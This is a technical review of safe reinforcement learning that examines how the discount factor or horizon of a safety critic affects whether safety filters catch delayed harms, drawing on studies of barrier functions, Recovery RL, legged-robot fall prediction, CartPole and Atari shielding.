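Engineers often build safety filters from control barrier functions. Such a function is positive in every unsafe state, and wherever it is zero or negative, some available action can keep it from rising above zero. The filter changes the proposed action as little as possible while keeping the function at or below zero. Finding a valid function is difficult when motors and brakes have limited strength, so researchers train neural networks to represent one.

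So, Serlin and colleagues (2023), in *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function*, prove that the undiscounted safety value of any fixed policy is a control barrier function. A network can therefore learn one by predicting the worst ℓ that will occur under that policy. But a large constant also satisfies the undiscounted training equation, as 3 did in the two-state loop. So and colleagues rule it out with a discount rate η per second (the paper writes λ):

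V(x₀) = max over t of [∫₀ᵗ η·e^(−ηs)·ℓ(x_s) ds + e^(−ηt)·ℓ(x_t)]

With η = 0, the safety value is the highest ℓ in the whole future. As η grows without limit, it approaches the current ℓ. According to So and colleagues, choosing η implicitly sets the safety horizon. For a controller that acts every Δt seconds, η corresponds to a discount factor of γ_c = e^(−η·Δt), and the effective horizon is about 1/η seconds. For example, η = 0.5 gives a horizon of about two seconds, and at 50 decisions a second it corresponds to γ_c ≈ 0.99.

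With any η above zero, V no longer satisfies the barrier condition. Suppose ℓ is −1 until a violation, when it becomes +1 and the episode ends. With η = 0.5, V is −0.55 three seconds before the violation and +0.21 one second before it. V crosses zero about 1.4 seconds before the violation, while ℓ is still −1, so a robot that needs two seconds to stop would get the warning too late.

So and colleagues therefore start with a small η and reduce it to zero during training. They also use the resulting filter as a new policy, learn its safety value, and repeat. In theory the filter's safe region is at least as large as the original policy's, and in practice it often grew. In a simulation of two drones avoiding a moving obstacle, two repetitions reduced the share of unsafe starting states to nearly zero, 90% below the next best method. The experiment didn't measure how much of this reduction came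 from lowering η.

They warn that a trained network has no safety guarantee until someone verifies that it satisfies the barrier condition. Reducing η to zero makes the correct solution a valid barrier function, but the network may not have learned that solution.

### λ-Reachability

The methods so far, except So and colleagues', update each state's estimate from the next state's. Information about a fall then moves back one step per round, so a critic needs about 50 rounds to learn that a state leads to a fall 50 steps later. A learner could avoid this by waiting for the end of a recording and using the highest ℓ it contains, but that requires complete recordings, and the results can vary a lot from one run to the next.

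Chen and colleagues combine the two approaches. To calculate a training target for a recorded state, their method

1. draws a random backup length n, with an average of 1/(1 − λ) steps;
2. takes the highest ℓ over those n steps of the recording;
3. with probability δⁿ, also takes the critic's current estimate for the state after those steps, and uses it as the target if it is higher.

In the remaining cases, the method does not use the estimate. Both λ and δ are below 1. When λ = 0, n is always 1, and the average target is the same as in Fisac and colleagues' equation, with δ in place of γ_c.

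The proof of contraction compares two different estimates. Both targets contain the same recorded values of ℓ, so they can differ only when the method uses the estimate, which happens with probability δⁿ. Taking a maximum never enlarges the difference. Averaged over the random length n, each update therefore reduces the largest difference by at least the factor

E[δⁿ] = δ(1 − λ) / (1 − λδ)

This is below 1 whenever δ is. Chen and colleagues also prove that the learned, discounted value approaches the true, undiscounted value as λ approaches 1, even if δ stays fixed. The discounted value can't exceed the true value, because ignoring later steps can only hide a violation. It also can't be lower than the average of the highest ℓ over the first n steps. That average approaches the true value as backups get longer. A designer can therefore keep δ below 1 for stability and raise λ for accuracy.

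The separation isn't complete, because both parameters affect how far the value reaches. Adding up successive backups until the method ignores an estimate gives the average number of steps covered:

(1 − λδ) / ((1 − λ)(1 − δ))

With δ = 0.99, raising λ from 0 to 0.99 only doubles the reach, from 100 steps to 199. It also lowers the contraction factor from 0.99 to 0.50, which makes learning much faster.

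#### Results in simulation

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot with a fixed walking policy. They disturbed the robot at the start of each episode and trained critics to predict violations, meaning that its body dropped below 0.2 metres or tilted more than 45 degrees. The baseline was Fisac and colleagues' equation with γ_c raised from 0.9 to 0.99. They trained each critic for 2,000 steps.

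The main measure was how early the critic predicted a violation, as a share of the possible warning time. If a robot falls at step 50 and the critic first predicts the fall at step 10, the share is 80%. On flat ground, the critic scored 99.98% with λ = 0.99, 56.5% with λ = 0.5 and 26.4% with λ = 0. The discounted baseline scored 22.1%. The baseline also classified 49% of the states that led to a violation as safe, compared with 0.2% for the critic with λ = 0.99.

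The pattern was similar on slopes and stairs, where λ = 0.99 achieved 97.9% and the baseline 21.9%. When the robot also had to avoid balls thrown at it, the figures were 99.4% and 22.6%.

A critic that always predicts a violation would also score 100% on warning time, so this measure must be checked against false alarms. The best critic's predicted values were close to the true ones, so constant alarms probably don't explain its score. Its performance was close to that of a critic trained directly on the worst ℓ in each complete recording, which achieved 99.99% on flat ground.

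Most of the effect of λ probably comes from faster learning, so it is weaker evidence for a longer safety horizon than it appears. The next table compares the flat-ground results with the contraction factors and average reach calculated from the formulas.

| λ | δ | Average backup length (steps) | Contraction factor | Average steps covered | Share of warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 100 | 26.4% |
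| 0.5 | 0.99 | 2 | 0.98 | 101 | 56.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 20 | 0.83 | 119 | 99.97% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.50 | 199 | 99.98% |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.08 | 109 | 94.6% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.01 | 101 | 82.5% |

Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 hardly changes the reach but more than doubles the share of warning time. The settings λ = 0.5, δ = 0.99 and λ = 0.99, δ = 0.5 both reach about 101 steps on average, and their exact values should be almost the same, but their critics achieved shares of 56.5% and 82.5%. The critics with short backups had probably not finished learning after 2,000 training steps.

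The formulas ignore the end of each recording and the 200-step cap on backup length. Both limits shorten the reach mainly when λ is high, so they can't explain why the critics with long backups did better. With the cap lowered to 50 steps, the result on flat ground was still 99.98%, so the critic didn't need very long backups to give early warnings.

How far the safety value reaches may matter too. With λ fixed at 0.99, reducing δ from 0.99 to 0.5 roughly halved the number of steps covered and lowered the share of warning time from almost 100% to 82.5%. But this comparison doesn't isolate the safety horizon either, because δ also changes how much the critic relies on its own estimates. Chen and colleagues report that δ can also slow convergence, even though the formula gives a better contraction factor for a lower δ.

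#### Results on a real robot

Chen and colleagues also trained critics in simulation and applied them to recordings of a real G1 robot. They pushed the robot to test its balance and threw balls at it to test collision prediction. For balance, λ = 0.5 gave the best result, 84.3% of the possible warning time, compared with 80.9% for λ = 0.99. For collisions, λ = 0.99 gave 73.6% and λ = 0.5 only 48.8%.

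They suggest that long backups depend on a predictable future. The balance critic used noisy measurements from the robot's own sensors, while a motion-capture system tracked the balls along smooth paths. They recommend an average backup length similar to the usual time from the first sign of trouble to the failure.

The balance result is weak evidence for a short horizon. The 3.4-percentage-point difference is small compared with the variation between recordings, and the settings list a single random seed. The 25-point difference for collisions is more convincing, but as with the simulation results, either learning speed or reach could explain it.

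The comparison with the discounted baseline is less fair on the real robot. Chen and colleagues' critics had extra training terms that the baseline lacked, including one that directly rewarded classifying states correctly as safe or unsafe. Even with λ = 0, their critic achieved 41.3% for collisions, compared with 13.5% for the baseline. Backup length can't explain this difference, because both used one-step updates.

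The study measured only how well the critics predict violations. It didn't use them to control a robot, so it doesn't show whether the earlier warnings would have prevented any falls.

### When the discount leaves the classification unchanged

For some safety values, discounting doesn't change which states count as safe. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* uses a safe-arrival value, which rewards a system for reaching a small region before any violation. Inside that region, a simple controller is certain to keep the system safe. If the fastest safe route takes N steps, the best achievable value is γ_c^N, where γ_c is the discount factor. If no safe route exists, it is zero. The best achievable value is therefore positive in the same states for every γ_c between 0 and 1. The proof assumes that each action has only one possible outcome in a given state.

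Discounting even improves the policy here, because it makes only the fastest safe route optimal. Without it, every policy that eventually arrives has a value of 1, so an action that only keeps arrival possible looks as good as one that makes progress. An agent that picks such actions could put off its arrival forever.

In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) prove a similar result for harm. A policy's expected discounted cost is zero in exactly those states from which the policy never causes a violation. A longer horizon therefore doesn't help a designer who has exact values and only needs to know whether the policy ever causes a violation from a given state.

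In practice, a filter usually needs a threshold above zero, so the discount limits how long a recovery it can accept. A filter that requires a safe-arrival value of at least 0.5 accepts guaranteed recoveries of up to 68 steps with γ_c = 0.99, but only up to 6 steps with γ_c = 0.9.

A network's errors have the same effect even without a threshold. Errors of around 0.01 hide recoveries that take more than about 44 steps with γ_c = 0.9, or about 460 with γ_c = 0.99.

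A safety filter becomes too cautious when its critic discounts recovery, because a slow recovery then looks like no recovery. It becomes too permissive when the critic discounts harm. A longer horizon therefore allows more actions if the critic predicts recovery and fewer if it predicts harm.

The discount can also matter without a threshold or approximation if the agent must rank its actions. In a noisy environment, almost every state may have some chance of recovery, so a positive value is weak evidence of safety. Suppose one action leads to recovery in 10 steps with probability 0.5, and another in 100 steps with probability 0.9. With γ_c = 0.99, their values are 0.45 and 0.33, so the agent chooses the first action, which is more likely to fail. With γ_c = 0.999, the values are 0.50 and 0.81, so it chooses the second.

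An agent that is already violating a safety limit faces a similar choice. Ganai and colleagues train such an agent to minimise its discounted future cost. They prove that, without randomness, it will return to safety whenever it can, provided the discount factor γ_c is close enough to 1. Suppose staying costs 1 per step forever, while leaving costs 10 per step for three steps and nothing afterwards. With γ_c = 0.9, the discounted cost is 10 for staying and 27 for leaving, so the agent stays. With γ_c = 0.99, the costs are 100 and 30, so it leaves. The agent switches from staying to leaving at a γ_c of about 0.965.

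*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* avoids the threshold problem by using the discounted value only to train a backup policy, not in the final filter. The filter simulates that policy with a known model of the system and checks whether the system reaches the safe region within a fixed time. With a longer time limit, more recoverable states pass this check, but each decision has more constraints.

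In a simulated drone task, the learned backup policy could recover from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for a conventional controller. The filtered agent stayed within the safety limit in all 10,000 test episodes. These guarantees depend on an accurate model, but they don't require the critic to value distant events correctly.

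## Experiments that vary how far a safety critic looks

Chen and colleagues measured how early a critic predicts a violation, but a designer also needs to know how the safety horizon affects an agent that acts on those predictions. Very few experiments change only this horizon. The main evidence comes from a method whose γ_c was tuned separately for each task, a walking robot tested with four prediction windows, and a balancing task tested with three discount factors.

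### Recovery RL

In 2020, Thananjeyan and colleagues gave the safety critic in Recovery RL its own discount factor. A task policy, trained only for reward, proposes each action, and a separate recovery policy takes over if the critic's predicted risk exceeds a threshold ε. The critic first learns from recorded violations, so the agent doesn't have to cause every violation the critic learns from.

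When the recovery policy takes over, the task policy still learns as if its own proposed action had produced the outcome, so it can learn which actions trigger a recovery. When trained without this step, the agent rarely completed its task.

Thananjeyan and colleagues used six simulated tasks and a surgical robot. In the navigation tasks, the agent has to reach a goal without hitting anything. In the block tasks, a gripper has to lift one block out of a group without toppling any. The researchers tuned γ_c and ε together for each task to get the highest ratio of successes to violations. One version of the recovery policy plans with a learned model of the environment, and the other learns directly which actions lower the predicted risk.

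The table lists the values they chose. The last column, calculated from γ_c and ε, gives the earliest point at which an exact critic would hand over control, measured in steps before a violation that is certain to happen.

| Task | Recovery policy | γ_c | ε | Effective horizon (steps) | Earliest handover (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | Either | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5 | 5 |
| Navigation 2 | Either | 0.65 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 3 |
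| Maze | Either | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 | 2 |
| Maze seen through a camera | No model | 0.65 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 5 |
| | With model | 0.6 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Blocks | No model | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 | 4 |
| | With model | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6.7 | 6 |
| Blocks with a moving obstacle | No model | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6.7 | 6 |
| | With model | 0.85 | 0.25 | 6.7 | 8 |
| Surgical robot | No model | 0.55 | 0.05 | 2.2 | 5 |

These horizons are very short. In the maze, the recovery policy takes over at most two steps before a collision that is certain, and only one step before a collision with probability 0.5. The discount factor alone is a poor guide to how early the agent reacts. The surgical robot has a γ_c of 0.55 and the first navigation task has 0.8, but both allow five steps of warning because the surgical robot's threshold is much lower.

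The planning version of the recovery policy looks further ahead than the critic that activates it. It adds up the predicted risk over the next 5 to 15 steps of its model and chooses the actions with the lowest total. In both block tasks, this version did much better than the one without a model. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning compensates for errors in the critic, but looking further ahead during the recovery could also have helped.

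#### Maps of the predicted risk

Thananjeyan and colleagues mapped the critic's predictions for the navigation tasks at different values of γ_c. At low values, the predicted risk rises sharply next to an obstacle. At higher values, it rises gradually from further away, so the agent can detect a possible collision earlier. At the highest value, high risk spreads so far across the map that safe and unsafe states become hard to tell apart.

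This blurring may not be an error. The maps show the critic before the agent has practised the task. The experimenters collected the training data by placing the agent at random positions and steering it into the nearest obstacle, and in the maze about one recorded step in nine contained a violation. An untrained policy will probably hit a wall eventually from almost any position, so its long-range risk may be high almost everywhere. A critic that assumes more careful behaviour might still separate safe states from unsafe ones at a higher γ_c.

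The maps also don't show how many violations an agent would commit at each value of γ_c. On the block task, Recovery RL had few violations over a range of thresholds for the values that Thananjeyan and colleagues tried. For the other tasks, they give the values they chose but no results for the ones they rejected.

#### Violations during a recovery

Thananjeyan and colleagues also measured the share of violations that happened while the recovery policy was already in control. It was 83% to 86% in the maze, 95% to 98% in the block task, and 58% to 72% in the camera maze. They conclude that the critic usually predicted the violation, but the recovery policy couldn't prevent it. They suggest that such a critic could still be useful for calling a human supervisor.

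A safety horizon that is too short would produce the same pattern. If the critic raises the alarm when a violation can no longer be avoided, the recovery policy takes over and fails, however good it is. Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge that they count these failures against the recovery policy. With at most two steps of warning in the maze, late alarms may well explain some of the violations there. A human supervisor would also receive such alarms too late.

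In two tasks, the critic often gave no warning before a violation. With the moving obstacle, the recovery policy was active in 55% of violations without a model and 27% with one. On the surgical robot, it was active in none. A longer horizon probably wouldn't have solved the problem on the surgical robot. Even at γ_c = 0.55, the discounted risk one step before a certain collision is 0.55, which is eleven times the threshold. A critic that missed it must have underestimated the immediate risk.

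Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation, and about 3 times on the surgical robot. This is strong evidence for the method but not for its safety horizon, because the competing methods with a safety critic had similar horizons. On every task, those methods used the same γ_c and threshold as at least one version of Recovery RL. The planning version had a different γ_c on two tasks, 0.85 instead of 0.75 for the blocks and 0.6 instead of 0.65 for the camera maze. Thananjeyan and colleagues also don't report a value for γ_r, so their results can't show how far apart the two discount factors should be.

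### Safety critics without a separate horizon

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses the same discount factor for reward and failure. It makes the agent cautious by training its critic to overestimate risk. An extra term in the training objective raises the predicted risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the recorded data. Actions the agent has rarely tried therefore look more dangerous than familiar ones.

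Their filter's threshold depends on the discount factor:

ε = (1 − γ) · (permitted failure rate − recent failure rate)

With a permitted rate of 3% and no recent failures, the threshold ε is 0.003 at γ = 0.9 and 0.0003 at γ = 0.99. A longer horizon therefore lowers the threshold, and it also raises the predicted risk. But the practical version of the filter samples 100 actions and executes the one with the lowest predicted risk, whether or not that risk is below ε. The horizon then matters only if it changes which action looks safest, or through the separate limit on risk during training.

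Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that each new policy will probably stay within the permitted failure rate if the critic overestimates risk by enough. The main term in the required overestimate is proportional to γ/(1−γ), which grows by a factor of 11 as γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99. In their theory, a longer horizon therefore requires either a more pessimistic critic or smaller policy updates.

Their method reduced failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier methods on simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, run with four random seeds. When they lowered the permitted failure rate, the agent failed less often but took longer to learn its task. They varied this limit but not the horizon, so the experiments show that a pessimistic critic can reduce failures without a separate γ_c, but not whether a separate one would reduce them further.

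Some software for comparing methods also uses equal discount factors. *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a library of five safe reinforcement learning methods for autonomous driving, sets both γ_r and γ_c to 0.99 for all of them. One of the five does not need a safety discount factor because it is a filter that predicts only the cost of the next step.

Recovery RL is also among the five, with a threshold of 0.1. At γ_c = 0.99, an exact critic would trigger the recovery policy up to 229 steps before a certain violation, compared with 2 to 8 steps in the original experiments. The library also doesn't pretrain the critic on recorded violations, and it lets an episode continue after a violation because ending it made driving too hard to learn. Its test of Recovery RL is therefore very different from the original, and comparing methods at these settings may measure how well each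 one works with a long safety horizon.

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, compare their method with PPO-Lagrangian, a common algorithm that adjusts the weight on cost during training. They run PPO-Lagrangian with different discount factors for the task and for safety. With γ_r at 0.99 and γ_c at 0.97, the task value has a horizon of 100 steps and the safety value has a horizon of 33. They describe these settings as standard and don't test others.

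### Predicting falls within a fixed window

Ju and colleagues ran the most direct test of the safety horizon. They simulated a four-legged robot that makes 50 decisions a second and trained its critic to predict whether the robot would stay upright for the next H steps. Changing H changes the critic's horizon but not the discount factor for the task reward.

#### How the critic learns

The critic learns from recorded walks. A state is a safe example if the robot stays up for the next H steps, and an unsafe one if it falls. Unsafe examples get a weight of 0.95^n, where n is the number of steps until the fall, because Ju and colleagues consider the label less reliable when the fall is further away. A state 5 steps before a fall gets a weight of 0.77, one 25 steps before gets 0.28, and one 50 steps before gets 0.08.

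These weights can strongly change the learned risk. Suppose half of the visits to some state in the training data lead to a fall exactly 50 steps later and the other half are safe. The weights alone would lower the learned risk from 50% to 7%. If the falls came after 25 steps instead, the weights would lower it to 22%.

The choice of training examples has the opposite effect. Ju and colleagues draw 80% of each training batch from unsafe examples, however rare falls are, which makes the critic more pessimistic. With a longer window, more of these examples come from long before the fall. At H = 50, about half come from more than 25 steps before it, when the robot may still be walking normally. Changing H therefore changes which examples the critic learns from as well as how far ahead it predicts.

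The training objective also discourages sudden changes in the critic's output. Ju and colleagues train five critics and average the most pessimistic 40% of their predictions.

#### How the filter changes an action

The filter doesn't simply reject actions above a risk threshold. It requires that

next safety score ≥ current score − 0.5 · (current score − 0.5)

If the current score is 0.9, the next one must be at least 0.7, but if it is 0.3, the next one must be at least 0.4, so the robot has to become safer. When a proposed action fails this requirement, the filter estimates which change to the action would raise the score fastest and changes it in that direction just enough to meet the requirement. The filter relaxes the requirement slightly when the five critics disagree. The robot trains with the filter switched on, and an extra term in its objective encourages it to propose actions the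 filter won't need to change.

#### Results for four windows

Ju and colleagues trained the robot on flat ground and then tested it on flat and uneven ground. In one set of tests they added large random errors to its actions, and in the other they gave it sudden pushes of double the usual strength. They varied how often these disturbances occurred and compared windows of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps over five random seeds.

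The robot was more robust with a filter than without one at every window length tested. It fell more often under strong disturbances with H = 1 than with longer windows. It earned less reward with H = 50 than with H = 25 and in some tests completed fewer episodes, especially on uneven ground with frequent pushes. The 25-step window, which covers half a second, was the best or close to the best in most tests.

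Ju and colleagues publish these results as curves without a table of figures, so the size of the differences is uncertain. They tested no windows between 25 and 50 steps, where the best one could lie. Their list of settings gives H as 5, which isn't in the comparison, so it is unclear which window produced their main results.

A more serious problem is that the filter's numerical requirement was the same for every window. The probability of falling within 50 steps is at least as high as the probability of falling within 25, so the same requirement is stricter for the longer window, which might explain the lower reward at H = 50.

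#### Earlier warnings and more false alarms

Ju and colleagues also compared their critic with SafeFall, an existing fall predictor. Their version of SafeFall is trained to treat the last five steps (100 milliseconds) before a fall as unsafe, the first two-thirds of a recording as safe, and the part in between as ambiguous. The comparison therefore also varies the length of the warning period, although the two predictors differ in other ways.

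| | Their critic, flat ground | SafeFall, flat ground | Their critic, uneven ground | SafeFall, uneven ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average warning before a fall (steps) | 30.0 | 12.1 | 24.8 | 16.8 |
| Unsafe episodes predicted as safe | 8.0% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| Safe episodes predicted as unsafe | 7.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |

Ju and colleagues' critic warned earlier and missed fewer falls than the other predictor, but it raised more than four times as many false alarms. When they used each predictor in a safety filter, the two performed similarly under random action errors, and the critic did better under pushes. Earlier warnings seem worth some false alarms here. But the error rates are hard to reconcile with the overall accuracy they report, which is only 55% to 62% for both predictors.

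The 30-step average warning time on flat ground is also longer than the recommended 25-step window. A critic that perfectly predicted falls within 25 steps would not warn that early, so either this test used a different window or some of the early warnings came from excessive caution rather than accurate prediction.

### Three discount factors on CartPole

Eisele and colleagues found that changing the discount factor had no significant effect. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, learns a simulator of the environment from recorded data, then trains a safety filter inside it. The filter has to avoid both failures and situations where the simulator is unreliable. As the agent collects more data, the simulator becomes reliable in more situations, so the filter can allow more actions.

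In each state, the filter draws a boundary between permitted and forbidden actions, and replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. It receives a reward of 1 for every safe step and a penalty of 1/(1−γ_c) for a failure, and training also penalises it for forbidding too much. If a failure comes after T steps, the discounted total, without the penalty for forbidding actions, is

(1 − 2γ_c^T) / (1 − γ_c)

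At γ_c = 0.99, this total is positive only if the failure is at least 69 steps away.

The test of the discount factor used CartPole, in which a cart has to balance an upright pole by moving along a track. This version adds a goal near the end of the track, so the cart has to move fast and then brake in time without letting the pole tilt too far. Across runs with γ = 0.98, 0.99 and 0.995, with ten random seeds each, neither the final reward nor the total number of failures changed significantly.

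The safety filter and the task policy have separate discount factors, γ_SF and γ, both normally 0.99. Eisele and colleagues write only γ when they describe this test, so it isn't clear which horizon they changed. If they changed the task's factor alone, the test doesn't show the effect of changing the safety horizon. If they changed both, a benefit from one change could have hidden a loss from the other.

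Even if the filter's factor did change, the test covers only horizons of 50, 100 and 200 steps (γ_c = 0.98, 0.99 and 0.995). Eisele and colleagues assume elsewhere in their method that once failure is unavoidable in CartPole, it happens within at most about 10 to 50 steps. A failure 50 steps away has a weight of 0.36, 0.61 and 0.78 at these values of γ_c, so all three horizons are long enough to detect it. A γ_c of 0.8 or 0.9 would have better tested whether a short horizon causes failures.

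Failures were also too rare for ten runs to distinguish a slightly better horizon from a slightly worse one, though ten runs can still show that a setting is disastrous. In the main experiment, with a discount factor of 0.99, the method failed at most once per run on CartPole.

The penalty for failure may also have reduced the effect of the discount factor. It rises from 50 to 200 between γ_c = 0.98 and 0.995, in proportion to the most reward the filter can earn by staying safe, so failure remains equally bad relative to safety. But the penalty for forbidding actions stays fixed, so excessive caution is penalized relatively less at a longer horizon. This side effect was apparently too small to matter on this task.

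### Why intermediate horizons can do best

A horizon that is too short misses failures that develop over several steps, which probably explains why the one-step window did worst under strong disturbances in Ju and colleagues' tests.

A long horizon can cause excessive caution even when the critic is exact. Suppose random pushes have a 2% chance of knocking over a robot at each step, whatever it does. Its chance of staying up is 60% over 25 steps but only 36% over 50. If the filter requires a safety score of at least 0.5, normal walking passes with the shorter horizon, but no state passes with the longer one. Under Ju and colleagues' rule, the filter would then require an improvement that no action can produce, and it could keep changing the robot's actions without making it safer.

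In this example, a designer could solve the problem by lowering the required score to 0.3. The filter could also compare actions with each other, because a risk that is the same for every action gives no reason to prefer one over another. Excessive caution at a long horizon is therefore not always a reason to shorten the horizon.

Learning errors are a second problem, and lowering the requirement doesn't fix them. Whether a robot falls 50 steps from now may depend on a push that hasn't happened yet. Two nearly identical states can then have opposite labels, so the critic needs many more examples to learn the real difference in risk. Ju and colleagues believe that their 50-step critic also fitted the training conditions too closely, which would explain why it did worse on uneven ground after training on flat ground. They didn't test how much of the drop in performance came from this close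 fit and how much from the stricter requirement.

Of these experiments, only theirs found worse behaviour at both ends of the range. Recovery RL's maps suggest that a long horizon can make a critic less useful, but they come from an early stage of training. The CartPole result is consistent with a wide range of horizons working equally well once the critic looks past the point of no return. In the λ-Reachability experiments, critics with a longer reach often warned earlier, but differences in learning speed could explain much of that.

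The best horizon also depends strongly on the task. Recovery RL's tuned critics react at most eight steps before a certain violation, while Ju and colleagues' robot did best with 25 steps. Neither figure is a sensible default for other systems, because step lengths differ and so does the time an agent needs to avoid harm.

In all of these tasks, harms such as collisions, toppled blocks and falls follow soon after a mistake. None of the tasks includes a harm that becomes unavoidable hundreds of steps before it occurs, and the case for a long safety horizon is strongest for such harms. The good results with short horizons therefore don't show that a short horizon would be safe for an agent whose mistakes take much longer to cause harm.

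## Short-sighted safety critics overseeing far-sighted agents

A critic with a horizon of only ten steps can check the actions of an agent trained to plan hundreds of steps ahead. Whether the critic prevents a harm depends on how late the harm comes and how much earlier the agent must act to avoid it.

### How late a harm must come to pass the filter

Certain harm n steps away has a discounted risk of γ_c^n. The filter refuses the action that leads to it as long as this risk is above the threshold ε, so the longest delay at which it still refuses is just under

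ln ε / ln γ_c

With ε = 0.1, the reach is 21.9 steps for γ_c = 0.9 and 229.1 steps for γ_c = 0.99. Harm that is certain to occur therefore passes the safety check if it is at least 22 steps away in the first case or 230 in the second. If the harm has probability p, ε/p replaces ε in the formula, which shortens the reach.

Lowering the threshold also extends the reach, but only slowly. With γ_c = 0.9, lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the reach to 43 steps. Matching the 229 steps of the longer horizon would require a threshold of about 3 in 100 billion, at which a learned critic would reject almost every action.

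### The second look

A harm that passes an early check may still fail a later one, which is enough if the filter reacts before the harm becomes unavoidable. Two cases with γ_c = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 have opposite outcomes.

In the first, a vehicle drives towards a wall and has to brake at least 10 steps before impact. A critic that assumes the vehicle will keep driving signals danger 21 steps before impact, which leaves 11 steps to spare. A critic that assumes the vehicle will brake reacts only at the point of no return, but the estimated risk there is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, so the vehicle still stops in time.

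In the second case, an inspection robot moves away from its only charger. When it has 40 steps of charge left, it is 40 steps from the charger and has to turn back to reach it. The estimated risk of going on is 0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015, so the filter allows it. The filter first intervenes when the robot has 21 steps of charge left. By then the charger is 59 steps away, and the robot runs out of charge 38 steps short of it.

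If k steps separate the point of no return from a certain harm, an exact critic prevents it only if

γ_c^k > ε

For the inspection robot, γ_c must be above about 0.944, which gives an effective horizon of only 18 steps. This short horizon is enough because a threshold of 0.1 lets the filter react to harm that is certain to occur even when it is more than two effective horizons away.

The task discount factor γ_r doesn't appear in this condition. A delivery vehicle may plan a trip of 10,000 steps and still need a safety horizon of only a few seconds, because it can brake in that time. Similarly, *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues, 2019) observes that checking whether a car can still slow to a safe speed takes a short plan, while driving comfortably and with foresight takes a much longer one. But a robot arm may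 need 200 steps to load a pallet that collapses thousands of steps later on a lorry, so its safety horizon has to be far longer than its task.

### Looking ahead in Atari games

In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe and Kroening (2021) took agents trained for high scores in Atari video games and tested filters on them that look only a few steps ahead. They wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games, such as not losing a life or not letting a gun overheat, and checked seven trained agents against them from 30 starting points per game. All seven agents violated 24 of the properties, and only four properties held for every agent.

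A bounded-prescience shield filters the agent's actions by using the game emulator to simulate what could happen over the next H steps. It permits an action only if some continuation stays safe for all H steps, and among the permitted actions it picks the one the agent ranks highest. If no action qualifies, the shield allows the agent's original choice.

Giacobbe and Kroening call a property shallow if a safe strategy always exists at most 10 frames before a violation, which means the point of no return is never more than 10 frames before the harm. For example, a player in the game *Assault* can avoid overheating the gun by not firing the last shot. With H = 5, two agents that had violated some of the shallow properties satisfied all of them without further training. A bound of three steps was enough for the properties the researchers considered simple.

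The shield doesn't help when the decisive mistake comes long before the violation. In *Bowling*, a bad throw can miss every pin hundreds of frames later, and by then no action can change the result. With H = 5, 26 of the 43 properties failed in every run of one agent and 21 in every run of the other, with or without the shield. Besides the short look-ahead, another possible reason is that some properties, such as bowling a strike every time, require almost perfect play.

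Simulating further ahead quickly requires too much computation. With n actions per step, there are up to n^H continuations over H steps. An Atari game has up to 18 actions, which gives about 1.9 million continuations for H = 5 and 3.6 trillion for H = 10. The shield usually needs far fewer, because it checks the agent's own plan first and looks for alternatives only if that plan fails. But simulating hundreds of frames is still infeasible. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) replaces the emulator with a learned model and uses safety critics to cover what happens after the simulated steps. This avoids the exponential growth, but how far ahead the shield looks then depends on the critic's discount factor again.

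These experiments fit the condition above well, because the short look-ahead worked for violations with a late point of no return and failed for *Bowling*. They don't show how an agent would adapt to such a shield, since Giacobbe and Kroening added it only after training.

### Constraints that ignore momentum

An experiment with simulated air hockey gave a similar result for a filter that accounts only for the present. In *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Günster, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a robot arm with three joints had to hit a puck into a goal while staying within limits on the position and speed of its joints and keeping its mallet away from the sides of the table. All the versions described here use a known model of the arm to correct the agent's actions, but they use different constraints.

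One hand-written constraint was forward-invariant, which means that from every permitted state the arm can always remain in permitted states. Another was not, so it can permit a state from which a violation is certain, such as when the arm is inside the table's edge but moving too fast to stop before it. With this second constraint, the arm did about as well as an agent without any safety method and violated the limits about as much.

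Günster and colleagues' own method learns the constraint instead. A critic predicts the discounted total of future violations, with an extra margin for unusually bad outcomes, and the method keeps that prediction below a threshold. With the learned constraint, the arm earned nearly as much reward as with the forward-invariant one and had few violations.

Günster and colleagues' agent learned more slowly than the agents trained with standard methods, though, and earned less reward in the end. They traced the lower reward to pucks that started near the edge of the table, which the arm couldn't hit hard without breaking a limit. When they left out those starting positions, their method's reward rose more than that of two competing methods, while the competitors' violations fell more. The competitors had been earning part of their reward by hitting these pucks unsafely.

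This is good evidence that a constraint has to account for what follows from a state. It doesn't show how long a critic's horizon has to be, because Günster and colleagues didn't vary the discount factor.

### Small risks that add up

A filter can also miss harm that could happen at any step. Suppose every step carries the same small chance h of immediate harm. The discounted risk is then γ_c·h / (1 − γ_c·(1 − h)), and the filter accepts the behaviour if this is at most ε. The table gives the largest h that passes with ε = 0.1, and the robot's probability of harm over 1,000 steps at that h.

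| γ_c | Largest permitted risk per step | Probability of harm within 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.2% | above 99.99% |
| 0.99 | 0.11% | 67% |
| 0.999 | 0.011% | 10.5% |

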